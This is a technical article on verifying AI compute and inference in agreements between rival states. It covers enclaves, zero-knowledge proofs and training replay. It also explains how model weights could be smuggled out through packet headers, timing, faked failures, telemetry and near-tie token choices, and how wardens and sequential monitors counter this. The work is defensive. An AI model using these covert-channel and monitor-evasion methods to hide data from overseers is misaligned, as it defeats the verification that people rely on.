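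Even a genuine enclave needs limits on its output because, as *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out, running software in a protected machine does not by itself restrict what the software sends out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore adds a controlled output channel that limits how much an evaluator could extract. An enclave with such a channel is probably enough for a company and its auditor, but hostile states would do better to use confidential computing as an extra layer of protection inside their own clusters.

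### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, none of the verifier's machines would have to handle the prover's data. The prover computes a proof that a model with committed weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. The verifier can check the proof anywhere without learning anything about the weights. Cankaya treats this as a second plan for when the technique matures.

The time needed to prove inference has fallen quickly. Cankaya bases his estimates on zkLLM, an earlier system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a system that is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published the same month as *Sable*, introduced FlashProve and listed checks on AI pacing requirements as a possible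 use. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports FlashProve's overhead.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400.7 billion parameters, 16 billion active per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Cost relative to ordinary inference | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
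| Hides the weights | yes | no |
| Covered by one proof | one token by default | the whole answer |

Proving a sample of answers is cheap, although proving every answer at these rates would be prohibitively expensive. Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so 3,200 such proofs cost about $205. If each challenged hash combines 150 answers, the cost rises to about $31,000. FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100, so 3,200 proofs over 1,024 tokens each would take about eight GPU-hours.

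An audit must also prove that the answers match the tap's hash. Solberg built a circuit for proving BLAKE3 hashes, as a step towards making Sable's proofs smaller. The circuit takes 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block, so 150 frames of 200 bytes would add less than two milliseconds.

The main obstacle is that both systems prove calculations with whole numbers, while AI chips normally use floating-point numbers and round them. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token as most likely as the original does at only 86.3 per cent of positions. A tap would have recorded the original's answers, so the proof would not match them unless the operator also served customers with the whole-number version. Some operators might accept that, since Solberg's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

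Repeated audits could also leak a closed model's weights. Solberg warns that this could happen with Sable after about 20,000 proofs, which an audit of 3,200 requests a day would reach within a week. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment to them covers at most 688,127 batches of proofs, and the system doesn't check the random choices that most services use to pick tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services that has no limit on the number of proofs but needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter.

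Replay in a sealed facility is still more flexible than proofs because it works with the models and software operators already use. Proofs could be adopted first for a few widely used models whose operators are willing to switch to whole-number versions.

### Replaying a training run

A verifier can check training by re-running short segments of it. In SciCheck, the developer records the weights and the optimizer's state (the running averages that guide each weight update) at the start of every segment, the batches of data used, and the weights at the end. The developer commits to these records with a hash tree. The verifier then re-runs randomly chosen segments and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones, relative to how much the weights changed during the segment.

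According to *ReplayAudit* (2026), an earlier method called Proof-of-Learning prioritized the segments with the largest weight changes. A prover that knows this could spread its cheating over many small changes, so random selection is safer.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that partial re-running can check practically every property of a training run, including the model's architecture, settings and data. The verifier must also check that the record belongs to the model in question. *Training Witnesses* (2026) does this by searching the committed record for a fingerprint of the final weights.

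The length of the segments determines the cost. *OVIG* (2026) describes it as a trade-off between how finely the verifier can check and how much evidence the prover has to keep. Consider a model with 671 billion parameters that trains for 500,000 steps of ten seconds each, or about two months. Each checkpoint takes up 5.4 terabytes if the weights and the optimizer's state need eight bytes per parameter. For a 95 per cent chance of detecting that 1 per cent of the segments are false, the verifier has to check about 300:

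| Segment length | Number of segments | Steps to re-run | Storage for checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 5,000 | 30,000 (6% of the run) | 27 PB |
| 10 steps | 50,000 | 3,000 (0.6% of the run) | 270 PB |

A facility with 1 per cent of the cluster's chips would need almost a year for the longer segments and about five weeks for the shorter ones. Training therefore requires a much larger facility than inference, where two GPUs could handle a day's sample. SciCheck reduces storage by letting the developer delete the other segments once the verifier has drawn its sample, but the verifier can't check them later.

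A consistent set of checkpoints doesn't prove that the training happened as declared. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might construct records that pass partial re-running without doing the full computation, and that the verifier therefore needs further tests. One test checks whether a checkpoint has memorised the data that the model supposedly just trained on.

Gradients sampled by taps inside the cluster are more direct evidence, because they show what the chips were exchanging at a particular moment. With ten-step segments, the facility has to replay at most ten steps to reach the one named on a sample's label. A match links the declared run to a particular cable at a particular time, while a sample that matches no declared step suggests undeclared work. The labels have to be precise because chips often sum gradients as they pass them along, so a captured tensor may combine the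 work of several chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs are much further from practical use for training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. The training run for Llama 3.1 405B processed about 5,000 times that many tokens every second. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, and the weights change at every training step.

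Long, stable training runs are the easiest to replay. Researchers also run many short experiments, often with code that changes daily, and many of these crash. An experiment that ends before its second checkpoint leaves no complete segment to replay. New code may also add numbers in an unpredictable order, which makes an exact repeat impossible. The parties could require a checkpoint at the start and end of every job, or exempt small jobs and limit their total computing power. Either rule would interfere with ordinary research more than the checks on inference do.

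Reinforcement learning is difficult for a different reason. Many machines produce the model's attempts at a task in parallel, sometimes with slightly different versions of the weights, so the facility has to record which version produced each attempt. It can then replay the attempts the same way it replays answers to customers, which covers most of the computation.

The scores are harder to reproduce because they may come from a program, a website, another model or a person, and a sealed facility can't repeat a web search. The prover would have to save each outside response as an input, and the tap at the edge would already have hashed it. If a response came from software inside the cluster instead, the facility would have to run that software too.

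### Whether the work was permitted

A successful replay doesn't show that the answer was allowed. A fraud campaign run on an approved model would pass every replay.

Screening for forbidden uses often doesn't require a replay, because a matching hash already shows that the text crossed the link. The facility can screen that text directly. Reading an answer usually takes less computing power than generating it, so the verifier could screen many more records than it replays. Replay is necessary when the rule concerns the model itself. The facility can then check the weights used in the replay against the whitelist, which requires no interpretation.

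Judging how someone used a model is less clear-cut. Cankaya suggests "inspector agents", AI systems that read the sampled data inside the facility and return a short verdict. He cites *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits each verdict to two bits. The agents would have to resist any instructions the prover might hide in its data.

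Mistakes would also be common at this scale. An inspector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless records would raise about 32 false alarms in a sample of 3,200. It may also miss real violations, since a single message from an influence campaign can read like ordinary advertising. To see the pattern, the inspector would need all the messages from one account, which is much more intrusive than a random sample.

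To check compliance with rules about a model's capabilities, Baker and colleagues propose running safety tests on the declared model in a trusted cluster. These tests are useful only when combined with replay, because otherwise a prover could submit a harmless model for testing and use a different one to serve customers.

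## Hidden signals in packet headers, order and timing

Replay and screening check only the content of the messages that leave a cluster. That content travels in packets, and the prover's machines choose each packet's headers, its position in the sequence and when it is sent. Since the taps hash only the payloads, a prover could send correct answers in packets whose headers, order or timing encode other data, and every replay would still succeed.

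### How much these choices can carry

Cankaya and colleagues start with the port, a number that a computer uses to match a packet to a program. A client opening a connection picks its own port, and any free number works equally well. If the client picks one of two ports according to a prearranged code, each connection carries one bit. At 1,000 connections per second, that is 125 bytes per second, or about 10 MB a day.

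This example concerns traffic into the cluster, where a covert channel hardly matters because a customer could hide the same message in a prompt. Outgoing connections are the greater worry. When a server inside the data centre opens a connection to fetch a dataset, it typically chooses from about 28,000 ports, so each choice can carry almost 15 bits of hidden data.

Other header fields have room for more. In 2020, Xing, Kang and Chen, in *NetWarden*, measured four of them, with and without the defence that gives the paper its name:

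| Header field | Purpose | Capacity without defence | With NetWarden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification number | Reassembling a packet that a router has split | 16 bits per packet | none |
| Initial sequence number | Starting point for numbering the data | 32 bits per connection | none |
| Acknowledgement number | Confirming which data arrived | 11 bits per packet | none |
| Receive window | Stating how much more data the receiver can take | 16 bits per packet | 2 bits per packet |

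A few hidden bits per packet add up quickly in an AI cluster. 100,000 GPUs can send 200 million packets per second. Hiding 16 bits in each packet would carry 3.2 Gb/s, enough to move a one-terabyte model in about 42 minutes. Even the two bits that NetWarden leaves in the receive window would carry 400 Mb/s, enough to move the model in less than six hours.

The timing of packets can also carry a message. Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon (2014), in *PHY Covert Channels*, varied the gaps between packets by less than a microsecond, which software at either end cannot detect. They sent 81 kilobits per second across nine routing hops and thousands of miles, with an error rate below 10 per cent. At that speed, sending a terabyte would take about three years, but sending a 2,048-bit encryption key would take about 25 milliseconds.

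A device can erase the gaps by collecting packets for 10 milliseconds and releasing them together, but the number of packets in each batch still carries information. For 200-byte packets on a 100 Gb/s link, Cankaya and colleagues calculate:

100 × 10^9 bits/s × 0.01 s ÷ 1,600 bits = 625,000 packets

log₂(625,000) ≈ 19 bits per window

That is about 1.9 kilobits per second, or 21 MB a day.

Cankaya and colleagues consider the order of the packets a much larger channel, although they don't put a figure on it. Ten packets from ten connections can leave in 3.6 million different orders, so their order can carry almost 22 bits, more than the count of a whole batch. If all 625,000 packets in a window belong to different connections, their order can carry at most about 11 million bits per window, or 1.1 Gb/s, which is enough to send out a terabyte in two hours. It is fairly realistic to assume that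 each packet belongs to a different connection, since a user rarely receives more than one token in 10 milliseconds. To read the order, an accomplice would have to watch the link just outside the building, before the packets take different routes, which is easy if the prover also runs the network there.

### From missile silos to network switches

This problem first came up in arms control. In 1978, the United States considered a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviet Union could check but the United States could not forge. As Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels*, the signatures could carry a hidden message, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand. At first the signatures could hide only a couple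 of bits, but later signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred.

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) recasts the discovery as a puzzle about two prisoners who may exchange messages only if the warden can read them. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, also by Simmons, restates the result. If a message includes *r* bits that prove its authenticity, the sender can use *h* of them to carry a hidden message without changing the visible one, leaving *r* − *h* bits of protection against forgery.

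A family of defences is named after the warden. A passive warden monitors traffic and reports anything suspicious, whereas an active warden changes or drops traffic. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) takes this distinction from earlier work. Detection alone is unreliable because honest traffic varies so much. Xing and colleagues give the example of a sudden delay, which could be a signal or just congestion. A device that overwrites everything the sender can freely choose doesn't need to distinguish signals from normal variation.

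Researchers had discussed active wardens for almost two decades before Fisk, Fisk and colleagues published a working one for internet traffic in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (2003). They asked how much detail honest users need, since a warden can safely destroy the rest. A network protocol's specification settles which bits matter, whereas in a picture that depends on what people can see. This lets a warden close some network channels completely and makes headers easier to clean than the text a model generates.

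NetWarden moved the idea into a programmable network switch, which made it fast enough for a modern data centre. Xing and colleagues designed it to protect servers from intruders and assumed that the network's owner could trust the switch. An agreement between rival states has no single owner in that role, so the Secure Gateway Device of 2026 takes its random numbers from both parties and lets both observe the warden at work. It also treats all the cluster's connections as one possible channel, whereas most earlier researchers examined each connection separately.

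### Rewriting the headers

The warden starts with fields whose values the connection doesn't use, setting padding to zero and clearing unused bits. It has to treat ports and sequence numbers more carefully, because both ends of the connection rely on them.

Suppose a customer opens a connection from port 50,112. The warden replaces this with a random number, 37,904, and records the change in a table. The server replies to port 37,904, and the warden uses the table to restore 50,112, so the reply reaches the right program. The warden also checks that the reply comes from the server port that the customer addressed, because the server could otherwise signal by using a different one. A second table covers connections that the data centre opens, because there the warden has to erase the data centre's choice of port.

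TCP, the protocol behind most data-centre traffic, also numbers the data it sends. If one computer starts counting at 1,000 and the warden changes this to 7,500, the warden has to add 6,500 to every later sequence number in that direction and subtract 6,500 from every acknowledgement that comes back. The other computer also chooses a starting number, and the warden has to handle it the same way.

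Each connection uses about 200 bytes of the warden's memory. Cankaya and colleagues expect roughly 1,000 connections at a time, which seems low for a large public service. A cluster that produces 200 million tokens per second serves six million customers at once if each receives a token every 30 milliseconds. A NetWarden switch can track 200,000 connections, so tracking a separate connection for each customer would take about 30 switches. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest dividing the work among many wardens, perhaps one per pod, which would make the load manageable.

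The rate of new connections could be a tighter limit. NetWarden's prototype can register only 1,200 per second, while 200,000 customers who each open a connection for a 15-second answer would need about 13,000 per second. The gateway could avoid this by keeping fewer connections to the servers open and sending many customers' traffic over each.

Fields whose legitimate values keep changing are the hardest to clean. The receive window depends on how much memory the receiver has free, so a warden that fixed it at one value could slow the connection or overload the receiver. NetWarden removes only the last few bits, so some covert capacity remains. Cankaya and colleagues cover ports and sequence numbers but not the receive window, which would need a complete solution at their packet rates. The warden could terminate each connection itself and open a new one on the other side, using its own window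 and acknowledgements, but that would require a more complex device.

The warden can't overwrite a packet's destination, because the packet would then never reach it. If a server may contact any of 1,000 outside addresses, each choice of address can carry about 10 bits. The server can also choose the length of each message. Padlipsky and colleagues gave an early warning that lengths and addresses can carry information even when the content is encrypted, according to a technical note from DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation. The parties could limit outgoing connections to a short list of addresses and agree on how software divides messages into packets.

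Each additional protocol brings more fields and rules. Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025), in *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels*, explain that each hiding method tends to need its own countermeasure, which makes general defences hard to design, especially for large networks. An AI cluster has an advantage because its operator could agree to use only two or three protocols at the edge.

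### Random numbers that neither party controls

A fixed formula for the sequence numbers would close the channel but weaken the cluster's security. Cankaya explains in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that early TCP software used predictable starting numbers. An attacker who guessed the next one could insert malicious data into someone else's connection or impersonate one of the computers. Modern software therefore chooses them at random.

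The parties then have to decide who supplies the random numbers. If the prover does, it can hide a message in them. If the verifier does, it can predict the numbers and break into the prover's connections. The Secure Gateway Device solves this with a coin-flip protocol, in which each party contributes a number without knowing the other's. A small version with four-bit numbers works like this:

1. The prover's device picks 1011, and the verifier's device picks 0110.
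2. Each device attaches a long random string to its number and sends the other device a hash of the two together. Without the string, the other device could find the number by trying all 16 possibilities.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks the other's hash.
4. Both combine the numbers with the operation XOR, which gives 1 wherever the two bits differ:

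1011 XOR 0110 = 1101

The warden writes 1101 into the packet. Without the hashes, the device that went second could choose the result. If the prover announced 1011 and the verifier wanted 0000, the verifier could simply answer 1011. The hashes prevent this, so one honest device is enough to make the result random. Even if the prover picked 1011 every time, the result would still be random as long as the verifier's number was.

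Real port numbers need 16 bits, and real sequence numbers need 32. The devices prepare a long list of random numbers in advance so that no packet has to wait, and the warden uses them strictly in order. Both devices know the list, so both can check that the warden wrote the right number. A fixed value is still better wherever security allows it. For example, putting a random identification number in each of 200 million packets per second would use 3.2 gigabits of random numbers every second, although the field matters only if a router splits the packet.

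Cankaya and colleagues slightly overstate the protection when they say that neither party can bias the result on its own. The device that reveals its number last can compute the result beforehand, so its owner could program it to fake a breakdown whenever the result is unfavorable. The parties would have to count and limit such breakdowns.

The list of unused random numbers must also stay secret. A prover that learned the list could not change a number, but it could choose which connection got it by deciding what to open next. A verifier that learned the list could attack the connections that the numbers were supposed to protect. Each device would have to keep the list from its owner, or the two devices could exchange hashes early and reveal the numbers only moments before the warden needs them.

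### Releasing packets on a fixed schedule

Packet timing can still carry a hidden signal after the headers are cleaned, so the warden also holds packets in a buffer, for example for 10 milliseconds, and sends them on a fixed schedule at the full speed of the link. It transmits them with its own laser, which removes any signal in the properties of the original light.

In Cankaya's earlier account, packets left in the order they arrived, which would have preserved the largest covert channel. In the later design by Cankaya and colleagues, every connection sends a fixed number of packets per window and the warden puts the connections in a fixed order, so neither the order nor the count carries any information. For example, if connections A, B and C are each allowed one packet, the packets always leave as A, B, C, even if C's packet arrived first.

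A constant rate is hard to keep up. A model that produces a token every 30 milliseconds has nothing to send in two out of three 10-millisecond windows. The warden could fill the gaps with dummy packets, but an accomplice who receives the answer could tell dummies from tokens and read a message in the pattern. So the tokens themselves have to leave at a steady pace, slow enough for the cluster to maintain even when it is busy, which would give customers somewhat slower answers. DST Group's note endorses an argument by Moskowitz and Kang that nobody can eliminate covert channels completely without significant operational costs.

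The prover can still choose when connections open and close. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to carry far less information than order and timing did, but they don't estimate how much. If the prover can delay each closure by up to three windows, it has four choices, so each closure carries two bits. At 1,000 closures per second, this would carry 2 kilobits per second, about as much as the packet count did. The warden could reduce this rate by closing connections only at longer intervals, such as once a second.

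### What engineers have tested

The Secure Gateway Device exists only as a Python simulation by Cankaya and colleagues, which processed about 39 Mb/s. They estimate the traffic of 100,000 GPUs at 320 Gb/s, about 8,000 times as much. The gap is only weak evidence against the design, because Python is slow and the simulation only had to show that the steps fit together. For comparison, they cite Google's Espresso system, in which one ordinary server handles 37 Gb/s of internet traffic in software. Nine such servers could handle the cluster's traffic if the warden's work were no harder than Espresso's, but nobody has tested whether that is true.

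NetWarden provides the best evidence from real hardware. On a switch with 100 Gb/s ports, it ran at 99.98 Gb/s per port and added between 3 and 101 nanoseconds of delay. Xing and colleagues also tested it against an attacker trying to send a 2,048-bit key through packet timing. Without a defence, the receiver read more than 80 per cent of the bits correctly once the timing changes exceeded 20 microseconds. With NetWarden, the receiver got about half of them right, which is no better than guessing.

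The high speed applies only to inspecting packets and rewriting headers. To disrupt a timing signal, NetWarden sends suspicious connections through a separate server that delays their packets, and that server could handle only 4.5 Gb/s before losing data. Xing and colleagues traced the limit to the packet-capture software and expect a faster connection to raise it. Simple buffering also cut the average sending rate by 25 per cent, so they had NetWarden send early acknowledgements that hide the delay from the sender.

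Cankaya and colleagues write that header scrubbing and re-timing have both run at more than 100 Gb/s. This is roughly right for scrubbing, but NetWarden's results don't support it for re-timing. *Delay Normalization Technique to Disrupt Covert Timing Channels Using Active Warden* (2025) reports that an active warden effectively prevented communication through timing, which is better evidence that re-timing works than that it can run at this speed. An AI cluster's warden would have to buffer every connection all the time, so re-timing at full speed is the part that most needs a hardware test.

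Cankaya and colleagues propose a small test of this kind, with one inference server, a warden built from FPGAs and one server for verification. They expect the work to take a small team of engineers a few months, and they also want specialists in network and physical security to attack the device.

### Faked failures

A warden can't forward a packet it never receives. If a server crashes partway through an answer, the customer sees where the text stops, so a prover could send a hidden signal by choosing that point and blaming the hardware.

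Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity from Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day at that rate. An answer of up to 8,000 tokens has 8,000 possible stopping points, which is worth about 13 bits:

96 × 13 ≈ 1,250 bits per day

A 2,048-bit encryption key would take less than two days to send this way, but a one-terabyte model would take millions of years.

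The estimate is probably too low, because the prover can also choose which answer to interrupt. If an accomplice has 1,000 connections open, that choice adds about 10 bits per failure. The estimate also counts only hardware faults, but software errors and lost connections interrupt answers too. A cluster of this size that writes 500-token answers completes about 800,000 per second. If one in a million breaks off, the 69,000 interruptions a day could carry about 78 kilobytes at 9 bits each.

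The main defence is to watch the failure rate, which the sealed facility can do because interrupted answers pass the hashing tap like any others. With an average of 96 failures a day, the count would vary by about 10 from day to day by chance. The verifier would soon notice if the count doubled, but not if the prover added a few failures. A prover with unusually reliable machines could also fake failures up to the normal rate, so the failure rate the parties agree to tolerate effectively sets the channel's capacity.

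Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the warden could inject failures that look exactly like real ones. An accomplice would have trouble telling which failures carry a message, though the prover could repeat the message until it got through. Customers would also lose some answers through no fault of the operator. Sending text in larger blocks might be a better compromise. If an 8,000-token answer leaves in blocks of 1,000 tokens, the prover can choose among only eight stopping points, and each failure carries 3 bits instead of 13, but the customer has to wait longer for each block.

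### Diagnostics and remote administration

Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device around answers to customers, but a data centre also sends out temperature readings, error logs and the results of administrators' commands. The tap hashes this traffic too, but replay can't check it, because nobody can recompute a past measurement such as a chip's temperature. The prover could alter the last digits of a reading without the facility finding a contradiction.

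Suppose that 100,000 GPUs each report their temperature once a second, and that three bits of each reading could take any value without looking odd. Those bits could carry 300 kilobits of hidden data per second, or 3.2 GB a day. Cankaya and colleagues rely on rules, rather than the warden, to limit this kind of channel. A rule might allow one reading per GPU every ten minutes, rounded to one of four temperature bands. That would cut the capacity to 3.6 MB a day, even if every reading were false. If the operator's staff read the detailed figures inside the building, only a daily summary would have to leave it.

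Cankaya and colleagues say checking compliance with such rules is trivial. The sealed facility only has to check whether the amount of unverifiable data, such as precise timestamps, single-use random numbers, fan speeds or power measurements, exceeds what the rules allow. That is true if every message follows a fixed format, but in free-form text an inspector would have to decide which details the prover could have chosen.

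Remote administration is mostly free-form today. An administrator can ask a server for any file, and log entries contain times, process numbers and memory addresses that no replay would reproduce. The parties could replace this with a list of permitted commands, each with a short set of possible replies, such as "done" or an error code. With 256 possible replies, each reply carries at most 8 bits, so the replies to 10,000 commands a day could leak at most 10 kilobytes. Someone would still have to read the raw logs to diagnose unusual faults, and would have to do so inside the monitored building.

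Even these short replies could leak more if each server signed its own. Simmons found that a signature can hide a couple of hundred bits, so 10,000 signed replies a day could carry about 250 kilobytes of hidden data, 25 times as much as the replies themselves. The gateway on the outer side of the warden should add the signatures instead, because it never receives the data that the cluster could hide in them.

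## Hidden information in model outputs

Once a warden has dealt with headers, order and timing, generated text is the largest covert channel left, and Cankaya and colleagues expect it to exceed the others by orders of magnitude. A warden can overwrite a port number, because any free port works equally well, but rewriting generated text would change the answer the customer wants. The text therefore passes the taps exactly as the prover's machines wrote it.

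Replay reduces the amount of information a prover can hide in a model's outputs but does not eliminate it. A language model draws each token at random from a list of likely candidates, so the same question has many legitimate answers. If the prover has recorded the seed, the number from which the software generates its random numbers, the verifier can have the draws repeated. Only one answer would then be correct if GPUs always calculated identically. In practice their results differ slightly, so a replay has to accept small deviations, and a prover can hide a message by choosing among the acceptable answers.

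### Why a replay gives a slightly different result

Chips round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose a chip keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds away each 0.4 and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

A GPU computes the long sums inside a model in blocks and then adds up the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split into blocks depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes at once. The same question can therefore get a different answer on a busy server than on a quiet one. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab argued, in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that changing batch sizes are the main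 cause of these differences. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable timing of parallel hardware.

Cankaya's tests support this. Repeated runs on unmodified software gave identical bits whenever he used the same type of chip, software, batch size and division of the model among chips. The exceptions were some kernels (small GPU programs for single operations) for compressed models. In these kernels, parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

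The differences are tiny, but they can change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs, even though the software always chose the most likely token. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

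### Checking tokens against the same random numbers

Much serving software draws a token by giving every candidate a score, adding a random number to each score and taking the highest total. The seed fixes the random numbers, so only the scores can differ in a replay. Here is an invented example for the sentence "The train leaves at":

| Candidate | Random number | Total on the prover's GPU | Total in the replay |
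|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.10 | 5.10 | 5.13 |
| nine | 0.95 | 5.15 | 5.12 |
| midnight | −0.40 | 2.70 | 2.71 |

The prover's server outputs "nine", while the replay would have output "noon". "Nine" trails "noon" by only 0.01, so rounding is a plausible explanation. If the recorded token were "midnight", the gap would be 2.42, which rounding could not explain.

Karvonen and colleagues use this gap as each token's score and average the scores over many tokens. They tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens per model in each of nine configurations. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The method distinguished a model compressed to four bits per weight from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing the key-value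 cache at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The results were worse when the verifier had to accept several kinds of hardware. Pooling honest runs on A100 and H200 chips meant that the averaged score for Qwen3-30B-A3B was no longer reliable for detecting a small change in how randomly the model picks its words. A verifier should therefore insist on using the same type of chip and the same software as the prover.

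Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of the model's internal numbers, which reveal four-bit compression after two tokens. The fingerprints don't protect against hidden messages, because a prover could write any text, run the model over it afterwards and record valid fingerprints.

The checking computer reads the prompt and the recorded answer together in one pass, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating the answer again. One mismatch then doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison. But reading the answer this way conflicts with a safeguard in Cankaya's replay facility, which withholds the recorded answer from the fast computer so that it can't fake a match. The facility could reveal each token of the answer only after the computer has output its own choice, but that would lose the gain in speed.

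### How much the tolerance can carry

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how much information a sender could hide within these deviations. They considered an intruder who controls a company's inference server and wants to send the model's weights to an accomplice inside ordinary answers. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server replays a random sample.

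The bound holds however the intruder encodes the message. If the check would accept *A* different tokens at a position, the choice among them carries at most log₂ *A* bits, so a position with one acceptable token carries nothing and a position with two carries at most one bit. The limit for a whole answer is the sum of the limits at each position.

A check based only on the seed would raise too many false alarms, because about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B received the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also check the token's rank before the random numbers are added. A token that is unlikely given the seed but among the model's top eight counts as "suspicious" and can carry at most three bits. An unlikely token outside the top eight counts as "dangerous", and they assume it carries as much information as a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

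They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information an intruder could send to less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. The abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² (1 per cent), but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent (0.01 per cent). Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure.

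The model's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so the maximum is about 17 bits per token:

0.005 × log₂(151,936) ≈ 0.09 bits per token

Cankaya and colleagues round this to 0.1 and apply it to a large cluster:

200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens/s × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits/s

At 40 Mbit/s, a one-terabyte model could leak out in less than three days. This estimate assumes that every GPU writes answers at full speed around the clock, that the prover controls all the answers, and that an accomplice can read them all. Between rival states, the last two conditions are easy to meet, because the prover runs the servers and can copy its own traffic just outside the building. Constant full-speed output is the least realistic assumption, and a cluster that spent half its time on other work would leak half as much.

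In other respects, the figure could be too low. It comes from one fairly small model and ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts and settings that produce more near-ties. It also covers only text, and an image model produces far more data per GPU-hour.

Against a careful sender, replay reduces the leak by perhaps a factor of ten, rather than 200. The 200-fold figure is based on the maximum of 17 bits per token, which applies to a server that sends random tokens, and even a simple filter for gibberish would notice those. Text that has to read naturally can hide much less, probably less than one bit per token if the earlier estimate for compressed text is right.

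Rinberg and colleagues derive a tighter limit for an accomplice who doesn't know the seeds. In their experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens were near-ties, usually between two candidates. This allows roughly 0.02 bits per token, or 8 Mbit/s for the same cluster. The limit is hard to rely on in an agreement between states, because the prover has to keep the seeds for the replay.

### Patient senders

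A later study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), tested actual hidden messages. It found that 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch, so a verifier can't treat a single mismatch as a violation. The study also applied the classification by Rinberg and colleagues as a simple alarm that sounds at the first dangerous token, and it went off in nearly every honest series of 250 answers. Rinberg and colleagues had left the operator to decide how to combine the evidence.

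Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead accumulate evidence from one answer to the next. Suppose that 10 per cent of honest answers contain a mismatch with a wide gap. The monitor starts at 1 and multiplies its value by 2.8 after each answer with such a mismatch and by 0.8 after each answer without one. For an honest prover, the average factor is:

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

The value therefore does not tend to grow. If the rate rises to 30 per cent, the value typically reaches 200 after about 35 answers. An honest prover would have at most a 0.5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm at 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The real monitor tracks seven gap sizes and adjusts its factors as it goes. Its total risk of ever raising a false alarm is 1 per cent, including the chance that the honest rates were measured wrongly.

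A sender who didn't know the seed was caught every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. A sender who knew it could confine the message to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur:

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Highest rate tested, seed known | Caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 bits per token | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 bits per token | 100% |
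| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 bits per token | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 bits per token | 0% |

The two models that hid the messages best are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier models have this design, but four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. At 0.03 bits per token, the 200,000-GPU cluster would leak 12 Mbit/s, so the estimate of 40 Mbit/s is not wildly pessimistic. A longer series of answers might have exposed some of these senders.

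The monitor also needs a trustworthy sample of honest traffic, produced with the same software and the same kinds of prompts as the traffic it checks. A prover that wanted to cheat would prefer noisy software, because frequent honest mismatches would make deliberate ones harder to detect. The parties would therefore have to agree on the software before measuring its normal error rate.

### A budget for unexplained information

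*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, proposes a more general test. All traffic from the prover's machines passes through a device called a verifier interlock, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for the results of undeclared work.

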